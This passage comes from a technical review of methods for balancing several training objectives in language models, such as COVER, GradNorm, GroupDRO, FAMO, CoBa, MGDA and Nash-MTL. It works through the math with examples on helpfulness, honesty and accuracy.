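On MATH-500, interference occurred in 18 of 20 runs with the two Qwen2.5 models and in one of ten runs with the third model, Qwen3-1.7B. The pattern across the models was the same when GRPO replaced a simpler reinforcement learning method.

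Results also varied among larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, the two models on which Lu and colleagues had already seen this problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51. But on Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.31 to 0.80, while the answers still became much shorter.

The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than the choice of weighting method, and it may also explain why results for the Dynamic method differ. When Lu and colleagues introduced Dynamic, they used it to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. It gave slightly higher accuracy than equal weights (0.836 against 0.830), with answers about a quarter shorter. On the small Qwen2.5 model, the two methods reached almost the same accuracy (0.361 for Dynamic and 0.359 for equal weights).

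Answer length may partly explain why models differ. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while the other four large models' answers shrank to about 100, which leaves little room to work through a problem. The one Qwen3-1.7B run with interference fits this explanation, because its answers shrank to about 210 tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.20.

### COVER

COVER (Covariance-floor Enforced Reweighting) monitors each objective's covariance and raises the weight of any objective whose covariance gets too low. After each update, it does the following:

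1. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between an objective's reward and the weight that the update gave to each sampled answer. It then averages over the prompts to get $c_m$.
2. It updates a running average, $\bar{c}_m \leftarrow 0.9\,\bar{c}_m + 0.1\,c_m$, because a single batch is noisy.
3. It compares the running average with a target $c_m^*$ that the developer has set. The shortfall is $\delta_m = \max(0,\ c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$.
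4. It multiplies the objective's weight by $e^{0.05\,\delta_m}$ for the next update.

If the target is 0.40 and the running average stays at 0.30, the weight grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps. If no objective falls short, the weights do not change. The targets are positive so that COVER can act before a covariance becomes negative.

The table shows how the target for accuracy affected the small Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

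| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The highest target raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. The default target did not help. In a single run on the same model, COVER ended only 0.04 below its peak, but judging by the averages, this seems to have been partly luck unless that run used a higher target.

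At targets of 0.20 and above, the running average never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. Steadily shifting weight to an objective the developer had singled out is a simpler remedy than reacting to signs of trouble, and a fixed but heavier weight on accuracy might work just as well. Lu and Jiang compared COVER on IFEval with fixed weights set to COVER's own averages. COVER scored higher on following constraints (0.714 against 0.676) but lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

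COVER also does not distinguish an objective at risk of degrading from one with nothing left to gain, because both have a low covariance. On the safety dataset, it raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 70% of the total, although the harmlessness score stayed at 0.999 throughout. This did no visible harm on that dataset. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* instead lowers the weight of objectives near their maximum.

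COVER responds too slowly to sudden declines. In the news summaries, coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. Coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but higher targets did not reliably prevent a collapse. COVER slowed the gradual decline on programming problems, cutting the drop from 0.141 to 0.090, but again reduced conciseness. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that it trades one objective for another and does not improve both.

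### What the covariance law does not explain

On IFEval, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness declined slightly, which is consistent with the law. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on less than 1% of training problems, yet test accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Coverage in the news summaries collapsed although its covariance was negative on only 2% of prompts. The law can also fail in the other direction. On the safety dataset, helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its average covariance was very slightly negative.

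Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law describing only one step, but that explanation seems incomplete. If the covariance is positive at every step, each step should raise accuracy a little, so accuracy should also rise over many steps. A brief negative period is also unlikely to explain the fall, because COVER's running average for accuracy on this model usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16. The objectives' gradients did not conflict either, since their inner products were mostly positive or close to zero. Something outside the law must be lowering accuracy, such as steps too large for the approximation, or updates for one problem that change the answers to others through the shared parameters.

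Memorisation is another possible explanation. The covariances come from training problems and the accuracy scores from test problems. Lu and Jiang trained on 60% of MATH-500, or 300 problems, for 315 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem about 34 times. It may have learned to give the answers to those problems without any working, while still needing the working for new ones. Shorter responses would then reduce accuracy only a little on the training problems but a lot on the test problems. Comparing training and test accuracy over the course of a run would show whether this happened.

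They also tested whether gradient starvation was responsible by penalizing large outputs, which had removed gradient starvation in a small classifier. Even the weakest penalty made the model choose its words at random, including in runs that rewarded only accuracy, so the experiment was inconclusive.

### The convergence analysis

To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang turn from single steps to whole training runs. They use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out flat places where training could get stuck below the best value. If $V$ is the average combined score for a prompt and $V^*$ is its maximum, the condition requires that, for some $\mu > 0$,

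$$\tfrac12 \|\nabla V\|^2 \ \ge\ \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

They derive a formula for $\mu$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\,\gamma - 2B\,\sigma_{\max}\right)$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that the model gives the best answer, $s^*$ is that answer's score, and $B$ is a bound on all scores. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the strongest effect the parameters have on the model's choice of words, and $\gamma$ is larger when the updates for different words in an answer reinforce one another. This analysis suggests that if $\mu$ is small or negative, training can stall at a solution that favours the easy objectives. The same procedure could then succeed on one model and fail on another.

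The formula cannot support this, because its assumptions make $\mu$ negative for every model that is not already optimal. It assumes that no word has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, so a best answer that is $L$ words long has a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$. This implies that $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most $1/(L\epsilon)$. Apart from a factor very close to 1, $\gamma$ is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the weakest of the effects. Since $s^*$ is at most $B$, the first term in the brackets is at most $B\sigma_{\min}/\sqrt{L}$, which is less than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. When $\mu$ is negative, the inequality holds for any model, so it guarantees nothing.

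Even a positive $\mu$ would only help the combined score converge, and that score can rise while an objective falls. Lu and Jiang acknowledge this and add that the quantities in the formula take too much computation to calculate for modern language models.

It is still plausible that $p^*$ plays a role. In the example with three answers, accuracy recovered only because the model already gave a short, correct answer 10% of the time. Qwen3 models may start out giving such answers more often than Qwen2.5 models do. Sampling answers from each model before training and counting the short, correct ones would test this with little compute.

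## Reweighting objectives by their loss or training speed

COVER belongs to a family of methods that monitor each objective during training and raise the weight of any that falls behind. Most measure progress from losses or gradients, and they define falling behind in different ways.

Suppose a helpfulness loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 and an honesty loss from 0.4 to 0.3. Helpfulness is behind if we compare current losses, but honesty is behind if we compare the share of the starting loss that remains, which is 25% for helpfulness and 75% for honesty. If no model could get the honesty loss below 0.3, extra weight on honesty would be wasted.

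### Loss compared with its starting value

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, wanted all the tasks in a shared network to train at similar rates. Their method minimises $\sum_i w_i L_i$ and starts with every weight at 1. At each training step, it does the following:

1. It divides each loss by its starting value to get the loss ratio, $\tilde{L}_i = L_i(t)/L_i(0)$.
2. It divides each loss ratio by the average ratio to get the relative inverse training rate, $r_i$. A value above 1 means that the objective is slower than average.
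3. It measures the length of each weighted gradient, $G_i = \|\nabla (w_i L_i)\|$, and the average length $\bar{G}$. To save computation, it usually does this only for the last layer that the objectives share.
4. It sets a target length for each gradient, $\bar{G}\, r_i^{\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ gives slow objectives more help, and $\alpha = 0$ gives every objective the same target.
5. It takes a gradient step on the weights to reduce $\sum_i |G_i - \bar{G}\, r_i^{\alpha}|$, treating the targets as constants so that the weights do not drift towards zero. It then rescales the weights to add up to the number of objectives.

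Here is one update for three DPO losses, which all started at 0.69. It uses $\alpha = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.025 for the weights.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Relative inverse training rate | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Gradient length | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Target length | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Weight after the gradient step | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.025 |
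| Weight after rescaling | 0.87 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

Honesty is furthest behind but gains less weight than harmlessness, because each weight changes in proportion to the length of its objective's unweighted gradient. This only slows the adjustment. If the losses and gradients stayed the same, the weights that meet all three targets would be 0.12, 0.72 and 2.16.

Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, by training a network to predict depth, the corners of the room and the direction each surface faces. Compared with weighting the three losses equally, GradNorm cut the errors by 4%, 8% and 10%, and on a smaller version of the dataset it added about 5% to the training time. None of 100 networks with random fixed loss weights did as well after the same number of steps. But a network with its loss weights fixed at GradNorm's averages did about as well as GradNorm.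 Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

Roy and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Learning to Teach Fairness-aware Deep Multi-task Learning*, used GradNorm to balance tasks. A second network chose whether to train each task for accuracy or for fairness between demographic groups, depending on which was harder.

The loss ratio depends on the starting loss. If a model nearly meets an objective before training, that loss is low, and the ratio can stay high even though the model does well on the objective. When the starting loss varies a lot between initialisations, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing it with a theoretical value, such as $\log C$ for guessing among $C$ classes. DPO losses avoid this variation because they always start at $\log 2$, but this means a model that is already honest starts with the same honesty loss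 as one that is not.

GradNorm also has trouble with objectives that stop improving. On a dataset of faces, the networks always ended up giving the most common answer for head pose and for whether the person wore glasses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such objectives.

### The highest current loss

GroupDRO ignores the starting point and tries to minimise the largest current loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed it for groups of examples within one task. In their bird dataset, for instance, only 56 of 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a network can do well on average by judging the bird from its background. Vári-Kakas and colleagues apply the same rule to objectives:

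$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}$$

If two losses stay at 0.6 and 0.3 and $\eta = 0.1$, the ratio of their weights grows by 3% per step and reaches 20 to 1 after 100 steps. The ratio stops changing only when the losses are equal.

GroupDRO's running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training. In the main comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, GroupDRO raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 64% to 91% in identifying birds, from 48% to 89% in identifying hair colour, and from 66% to 78% in judging whether sentences contradict each other. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points.

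These gains required strong regularisation or stopping training early. Without either, the networks fitted almost every training example, so all the training losses were close to zero, leaving little to reweight. On hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group was then 41% with or without GroupDRO. The same could happen with objectives, because a model with a low training loss on honesty may still be dishonest on new prompts.

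Raw losses also depend on units. This doesn't matter when comparing groups of birds, which share one loss function, but objectives often have different loss functions. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that GroupDRO undertrained the surface direction task on NYUv2 because that task's loss was numerically the smallest.

DPO losses share a formula, so they are easier to compare. In the two-parameter example by Vári-Kakas and colleagues, GroupDRO came close to the shared optimum in 823 steps, compared with 1,201 for equal weights. The benefit was much smaller when they trained Gemma-2-2b-it, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, on four objectives. Measured by wins minus losses against a reference answer, GroupDRO scored 1.1 points higher than equal weights on honesty and up to 0.6 points lower on the other three objectives.

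### Recent speed

A method can also compare how fast the objectives are improving now. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *FAMO*, define an objective's rate of improvement as the relative fall in its loss over one step:

$$\frac{L_i(t) - L_i(t+1)}{L_i(t)}$$

FAMO looks for the update that makes the lowest of these rates as high as possible, which usually makes them equal. Solving this exactly would require a separate gradient for every objective. FAMO avoids that cost by taking a step and seeing how the losses changed. It gives each objective a score $\xi_i$, converts the scores into positive shares $z_i$ that add up to one, and weights each loss in proportion to $z_i / L_i$. After the step, it updates the scores:

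$$\xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i - \beta\Big[z_i\Big(\Delta_i - \sum_j z_j \Delta_j\Big) + \gamma\, \xi_i\Big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log L_i(t) - \log L_i(t+1)$$

If the helpfulness loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while the honesty loss falls from 0.60 to 0.59, the first term lowers the score for helpfulness and raises the score for honesty. The $\gamma$ term gradually reduces the influence of older steps.

FAMO does not compensate an objective for slow progress earlier in training. If one objective has 25% of its starting loss left and another has 75%, FAMO treats them as balanced as long as both losses are falling by 1% per step. GradNorm would give the second objective a larger target gradient norm.

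FAMO needs only the losses, so it takes barely longer than ordinary training. Liu and colleagues tested it on QM-9, a dataset with 11 properties of molecules measured on very different scales. When one network minimised the average loss, its errors were on average 178% higher than those of separate models for each property. With FAMO, they were 59% higher. They were 78% higher when the network minimised the sum of the logarithms of the losses, which requires no monitoring, so most of FAMO's gain on this dataset probably came from removing the effect of the units.

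Relative changes become unstable when a loss is close to zero. One of the losses on CityScapes, a dataset of street scenes, was very small from the start, and FAMO's results there depended heavily on $\gamma$.

Gong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *CoBa*, designed a convergence balancer for fine-tuning language models. It measures speed on validation data, which the model does not train on, so it can notice when an objective starts to overfit. CoBa divides each validation loss by its starting value and fits a straight line to the recent results. The line's slope $\alpha_i$ is negative while the objective is improving. With $K$ objectives and a window of $N$ steps, CoBa computes two sets of scores:

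$$\text{RCS}_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{K \alpha_i}{\sum_j |\alpha_j|}\right), \qquad \text{ACS}_i = \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{-N \alpha_i}{\sum_{s=t-N+1}^{t} |\alpha_i(s)|}\right)$$

The softmax turns numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The relative convergence score (RCS) is higher for objectives that are slow compared with the others, while the absolute convergence score (ACS) is higher for objectives that are keeping up their own recent pace.

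Suppose three objectives have slopes of −0.004, −0.002 and 0. The first two are improving at their usual speed, while the third has just stopped improving. The relative scores are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the third objective gets the most weight, on the assumption that a flat curve means it has been neglected. The absolute scores are 42%, 42% and 16%, so it gets the least weight, on the assumption that more training would do harm.

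CoBa chooses between these readings with a divergence factor $D$:

$$w_i = D\,\text{RCS}_i + (1-D)\,\text{ACS}_i$$

$D$ stays at 1 while every objective improves steadily, and falls when the slowest one levels off or gets worse. An objective that stalls because it is hard to optimize can therefore lose weight when it needs more.

CoBa's extra pass over validation data made training 22–26% slower than with equal weights. Versions of GradNorm and FAMO that used validation losses were 78–101% slower. On code completion in five programming languages, a 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 29.4% of problems at the first attempt with CoBa and 27.6% with equal weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52.9% and 49.5%. CoBa also improved question answering in Bengali and Telugu, which had little training data, by 3 to 5 points over models trained on a single language.

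The original GradNorm averaged only 27.1% on the smaller model. Gong and colleagues suggest that its weights barely moved because they used the same small learning rate as the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues had updated the weights with a learning rate over 1,000 times the network's, so this comparison probably understates what GradNorm can do.

### Gradients as a sign of potential

Reinforcement learning raises rewards and has no natural loss to monitor. For the gradient-based version of dynamic reward weighting, Lu and colleagues instead compare the gradients of the objectives' average rewards $J_i$:

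$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta I_j/\mu}}$$

Here $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ limits how far the weights move. $I_i$ is high if an objective's gradient is long or points the same way as the others. Lu and colleagues reason that a long gradient means the model still has much to learn, and that agreement means learning one objective will help the rest.

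This can favour the objective that already dominates. In the toy network, helpfulness has gradient $(4, 1)$ and $I = 14$, while harmlessness has gradient $(-1, 1)$ and $I = -1$. Helpfulness therefore gains weight although its gradient was already longer. GradNorm with $\alpha = 0$ would reduce helpfulness's weight instead. A hard objective that the model almost never achieves also has a short gradient, so it can lose weight despite having the most room to improve.

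The method needs a separate gradient for each objective, so Lu and colleagues reduce computation by calculating gradients only for the model's middle layers. When they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with REINFORCE, the best checkpoints averaged 80% accuracy, compared with about 76% for three sets of fixed weights, and the answers were at least 10% shorter. Across three reinforcement learning methods, training reached its best trade-offs 6.1 steps sooner on average, out of about 70.

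A second version keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the combined reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint achieves a trade-off that no earlier checkpoint matched. It is the same for every objective, so it does not help an objective that is behind. GRPO's usual standardisation of rewards should cancel the factor, so the gains reported with GRPO may be due to chance.

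Good results in one setting are weak evidence that a method will work in another. In Lu and Jiang's comparison on maths problems, GradNorm, FAMO and dynamic reward weighting all improved every objective on Qwen3-1.7B, but on a small Qwen2.5 model they improved brevity and clarity while lowering accuracy.

### Loss that training cannot remove

An objective's loss can stay high because its labels are inconsistent, even if the model has learned everything it can. He and colleagues split the loss into three parts:

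$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{L(\theta) - L(\theta_\Theta^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta_\Theta^*) - L(\theta^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(\theta^*)}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

$\theta_\Theta^*$ is the best model the chosen network can represent, and $\theta^*$ is the best model of any kind. The first two parts sum to the excess risk. The Bayes error is irreducible because it comes from randomness in the labels.

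Suppose that annotators give the majority's answer in 95% of comparisons about helpfulness but only 65% of those about honesty, and that nothing in the data predicts who will dissent. The lowest possible average loss is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the majority's share. For a model that has learned both objectives perfectly, the signals are:

| Signal | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
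| Current loss | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Share of the starting loss that remains | 29% | 93% |
| Excess risk | 0 | 0 |

After 100 steps at these losses, GroupDRO with $\eta = 0.1$ would increase the ratio of honesty's weight to helpfulness's about 90-fold. GradNorm with $\alpha = 1$ would give honesty a target gradient norm more than three times helpfulness's. FAMO would raise honesty's score if honesty reached its minimum while helpfulness was still improving. CoBa is less vulnerable, because its absolute score lowers the weight of an objective that has levelled off.

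He and colleagues tested this by giving a network images that contained two handwritten digits and randomising many of the labels for one of them. When 80% of those labels were noisy, GradNorm and GroupDRO quickly put most of the weight on the digit with noisy labels, and accuracy on the other digit fell. Excess-risk weighting kept that accuracy almost unchanged. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the reweighting itself caused much of the drop.

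In the Office-Home benchmark, a network classifies objects in four styles of image. Most adaptive methods did better than equal weights when one style had noisy labels, but only excess-risk weighting still worked when that style's labels were completely random. Choosing the weights on a clean validation set did not solve the problem of noisy labels, because the model was still training on them.

### Why excess risk is hard to estimate

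A developer has to know the lowest achievable loss to subtract it. They could estimate it by training a separate model on each objective, but this needs an extra run per objective, and each run may not reach the lowest loss. FAMO also suggests subtracting each loss's minimum in its algorithm, but does not explain how to find it.

He and colleagues estimate the excess directly by treating the loss near the current parameters as a bowl:

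$$\mathcal{E}_i \approx \tfrac12\, g_i^\top H_i^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient and $H_i$ is the matrix of curvatures. With one parameter, a quadratic loss with an irreducible loss of $b$ has the form $L = b + \tfrac12 h(\theta - \theta^*)^2$. Its gradient is $h(\theta - \theta^*)$, so $g^2/2h$ equals $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, which is exactly the loss above $b$ and can be calculated without knowing $b$.

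The full matrix is far too large to compute for a neural network. He and colleagues replace it with one number per parameter, the square root of the sum of that parameter's past squared gradients, and drop the factor of a half:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i = \sum_p \frac{g_{i,p}(t)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau \le t} g_{i,p}(\tau)^2}}$$

The method then updates the weights as GroupDRO does, with $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$ in place of the loss. If the objectives use different kinds of loss, it first divides each estimate by its initial value, which brings back some dependence on the starting point. It also needs a separate gradient for each objective and has to store the running sums, which amount to 28 billion extra numbers for four objectives and 7 billion shared parameters.

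On the images with two digits, the estimates closely followed the true pattern once He and colleagues scaled them by a constant. However, the estimate can shrink even when training makes no progress. If a gradient never changes, the estimate after 100 steps is a tenth of its first value. This affects every objective, so comparisons between objectives are less distorted than the estimates themselves.

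A more serious problem is that an objective's gradient can be small either because the objective has reached its best value or because it is stuck far from it. Excess-risk weighting lowers the objective's weight in both cases, which is wrong if the objective is stuck. The opposite error occurs when GradNorm keeps raising the weight of an objective that cannot improve.

Disagreement between annotators can also be systematic. If the 35% who dissent about honesty are a group with consistent views, a model given the annotator's identity for each comparison could predict their answers, and some of the "irreducible" loss would become reducible. Without that information, excess-risk weighting treats the minority's preference as an error in the labels.

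### What each method equalises

Several of these methods only move towards equality, and the gradient-based version of dynamic reward weighting does not aim for it.

| Method | Signal | What it equalises |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Loss as a share of its starting value, and gradient length | Overall progress since the start |
| GroupDRO | Current loss | Current losses, by lowering the highest |
| FAMO | Relative fall in loss over the latest step | Percentage improvement per step |
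| CoBa | Recent slope of the validation loss | Speed on validation data, until an objective levels off |
| Dynamic reward weighting (gradient-based) | Gradient length and agreement with other gradients | Nothing directly; it favours objectives with apparent potential |
| Excess-risk weighting | Estimated loss above the best achievable | Remaining room for improvement |

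## Finding an update that improves every objective

Raising an objective's weight makes the next update favour it more, but the update can still make that objective worse if another gradient is longer and points the other way. Another family of methods uses the gradients directly to look, at each step, for a common descent direction, which is one that improves every objective. There are usually many such directions, and each method has its own rule for dividing the improvement among the objectives.

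### MGDA and the smallest gain

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$. A small step against a direction $d$ lowers that objective's loss by about $\eta\,(g_i \cdot d)$, so the inner product $g_i \cdot d$ is the objective's gain per unit of learning rate. MGDA makes the smallest gain as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le 1}\ \min_i\ g_i \cdot d$$

The limit on length is necessary because doubling $d$ doubles every gain.

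Solving this directly would mean searching over every parameter in the network. An equivalent problem, the dual, has only one unknown per objective. The smallest of several numbers equals their smallest weighted average, so the problem is the same as

$$\max_{\|d\| \le 1}\ \min_w\ g_w \cdot d, \qquad g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The maximum and the minimum can swap places here, because the expression is linear in both $d$ and $w$. For fixed weights, the best $d$ of length 1 points along $g_w$ and scores $\|g_w\|$. That leaves the min-norm problem:

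$$\min_w\ \Big\| \sum_i w_i g_i \Big\|$$

The largest gain that a step of length 1 can guarantee to every objective is therefore the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reaches the same relationship with a longer derivation.

MGDA uses that shortest average, $d$, as its update. Shifting a little weight towards any gradient $g_i$ cannot shorten $d$, so $g_i \cdot d \ge \|d\|^2$. If $g_i$ has positive weight, shifting weight away from it cannot shorten $d$ either, so $g_i \cdot d = \|d\|^2$. Every active objective (one with positive weight) therefore improves by the same absolute amount, and the others improve at least as much. If $d$ is zero, the model is Pareto stationary and no common descent direction exists.

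*Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) proved that repeating this step leads to a Pareto stationary point. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted the method to deep networks.

### A worked example

Suppose the helpfulness loss has gradient $(3, 0)$ and the honesty loss has gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their plain average is $(1.2, 0.4)$. A small step against this average lowers the helpfulness loss by about 3.6 per unit of step size but raises the honesty loss by about 0.4.

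For two objectives, Sener and Koltun give the weight on the first gradient as a formula, with the result clipped to lie between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{2.8}{13.6} \approx 0.206$$

The update is $0.206 \times (3, 0) + 0.794 \times (-0.6, 0.8) \approx (0.141, 0.635)$. Its gain is 0.42 for both helpfulness and honesty.

If the honesty gradient were $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the formula would give helpfulness a negative weight, which MGDA would clip to zero. The update would then follow the honesty gradient alone. Honesty would gain 1 and helpfulness 1.8, so an objective can improve the most even when its weight is zero.

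With more objectives, there is no simple formula for the weights. Sener and Koltun start from equal weights, find the objective that gains least from the current average, shift weight towards it by the best amount, and repeat. This takes little computation because it needs only the inner products between gradients. Computing a separate gradient for every objective takes much more. For networks in which all tasks use the output of one shared layer, they replace those gradients with gradients at that layer, which can be computed in a single backward pass.

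### When one gradient is nearly zero

The shortest weighted average of the gradients is never longer than the shortest gradient, so one short gradient is enough to stall MGDA. Suppose the honesty gradient shrinks to $(0, 0.01)$ while the helpfulness gradient stays at $(3, 0)$. MGDA puts more than 99.99% of the weight on honesty, and both gains fall to 0.0001. A higher learning rate hardly helps, because the direction is also wrong for helpfulness. A step of length 1 in MGDA's direction would give helpfulness a gain of 0.01, while a step of the same length along the helpfulness gradient would give it a gain of 3.

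MGDA stops when the gradient of any one objective reaches zero. If the honesty loss is then at its minimum, no other model is better on both objectives, so this one is weakly Pareto optimal. But another model may be more helpful and just as honest. Ta (2024) argues that researchers often overlook this weakness and proposes MGDA++, a modified algorithm that provably avoids it for two smooth, convex objectives.

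Noisy labels can stall training much earlier. In the previous section's example, the lowest possible losses were 0.65 for honesty and 0.20 for helpfulness. DPO losses all start at the same value, so equal gains keep the two losses equal if both objectives stay active. When honesty reaches 0.65, its gradient reaches zero and training stops, with helpfulness also at only 0.65.

Opposed gradients have a similar effect. In their 2026 work on gradient aggregation, Hu and colleagues trained an image classifier on data held by ten clients, with one objective per client. An attacker submitted a noisy, reversed copy of one client's gradient. MGDA gave each of the two opposed gradients a weight near one half, so they almost cancelled and the model learned little. Capping the weight of any single gradient made the model substantially more accurate under attack, without harming it when there was no attack.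 However, capped MGDA no longer guarantees an improvement for every objective.

In less extreme cases, MGDA favours whichever objective has the shortest gradient. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, Liu and colleagues report that a network trained with MGDA predicted the direction of surfaces with an average error of 24.9 degrees, against 28.2 with equal weights, but scored only 30.5 for labelling objects, against 39.3. In another experiment, they trained an image classifier on 500 labelled images, with two auxiliary losses that used unlabelled images. Accuracy was 67% with an existing method for weighting the losses and 49% with MGDA, because MGDA gave the main task too little weight.

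### Scaling gradients to the same length

One remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before solving the min-norm problem. LibMTL, an open-source library for multi-task learning, leaves gradients unscaled by default but lets users divide each one by its length, the current loss, or both.

In the example, the scaled gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their shortest weighted average is the midpoint, $(0.2, 0.4)$. Multiplying the helpfulness loss by ten no longer changes the direction, so the arbitrary choice of units does not affect which objective benefits. A short gradient also no longer dominates the update. With gradients of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$, a step of length 1 now improves helpfulness by 2.1 instead of 0.01.

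But a gradient's length also carries information, which scaling discards. A gradient is often short because its objective has almost no room left to improve. Suppose the honesty gradient is $(-0.006, 0.008)$ for that reason. Scaling treats it exactly like $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and a step of length 1 improves helpfulness by 1.34 instead of 3, in exchange for improving honesty by about 0.004. In real training, the direction of such a small gradient may be mostly noise from the current batch. A gradient of exactly zero cannot be scaled at all.

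*Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) for Pareto-Front Identification* describes a variant that uses the losses' second derivatives to address scale, but calculating these in full takes too much computation for a large network. Vári-Kakas and colleagues propose another adaptation of MGDA, called MGDA-Decoupled, to counter procedural unfairness.

### Bargaining over the update

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian et al., 2022) applies a rule from economics. It treats the objectives as players who must agree on an update $d$ of limited length. Each player's payoff is its gain from the update, $u_i = g_i \cdot d$. If the players cannot agree, the model stays unchanged and every payoff is zero.

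The mathematician John Nash studied bargaining problems of this kind in the early 1950s and proved that only one solution satisfies four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement gives one player more without giving another less.
- Symmetry: renumbering the players changes nothing.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the players would not have chosen leaves the agreement the same.
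- Scale invariance: measuring one player's payoff in different units leaves the agreement the same.

That solution maximises the product of the payoffs, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The resulting algorithm, Nash-MTL, solves

$$\max_{\|d\| \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i \log (g_i \cdot d)$$

At the best direction, the gradient of this sum has to point along $d$ itself, since otherwise turning $d$ slightly would increase the sum. This gives $\sum_i g_i/(g_i \cdot d) = \lambda d$ for some positive $\lambda$. Taking $\lambda = 1$ and writing $\alpha_i$ for $1/(g_i \cdot d)$ leads to

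$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad G^\top G\, \alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where the columns of $G$ are the gradients and $1/\alpha$ is the list of reciprocals. An objective's weight is therefore one divided by its gain.

With two objectives, the solution is to scale both gradients to length 1 and add them. In the example, this gives a multiple of $(0.4, 0.8)$, which is the same direction as scaled MGDA. The result would be the same if the helpfulness gradient were $(1, 0)$ instead of $(3, 0)$.

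Nash-MTL's choice is also proportionally fair. As Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, explain, this means that switching to any other option cannot raise the average percentage gain. If $u^*$ is the chosen set of payoffs, every alternative $u$ satisfies

$$\sum_i \frac{u_i - u_i^*}{u_i^*} \le 0$$

In the example, switching to MGDA's direction at the same step length would raise honesty's gain by 46% and cut helpfulness's by 51%.

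Navon and colleagues consider all four conditions natural for training except scale invariance, which they defend because one long gradient could otherwise dominate. Symmetry seems at least as questionable, because it makes all objectives equally important, which a developer may not want. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) drops symmetry and maximises $\sum_i p_i \log u_i$. The bargaining theory does not determine the weights $p_i$, so the developer or another procedure has to supply them.

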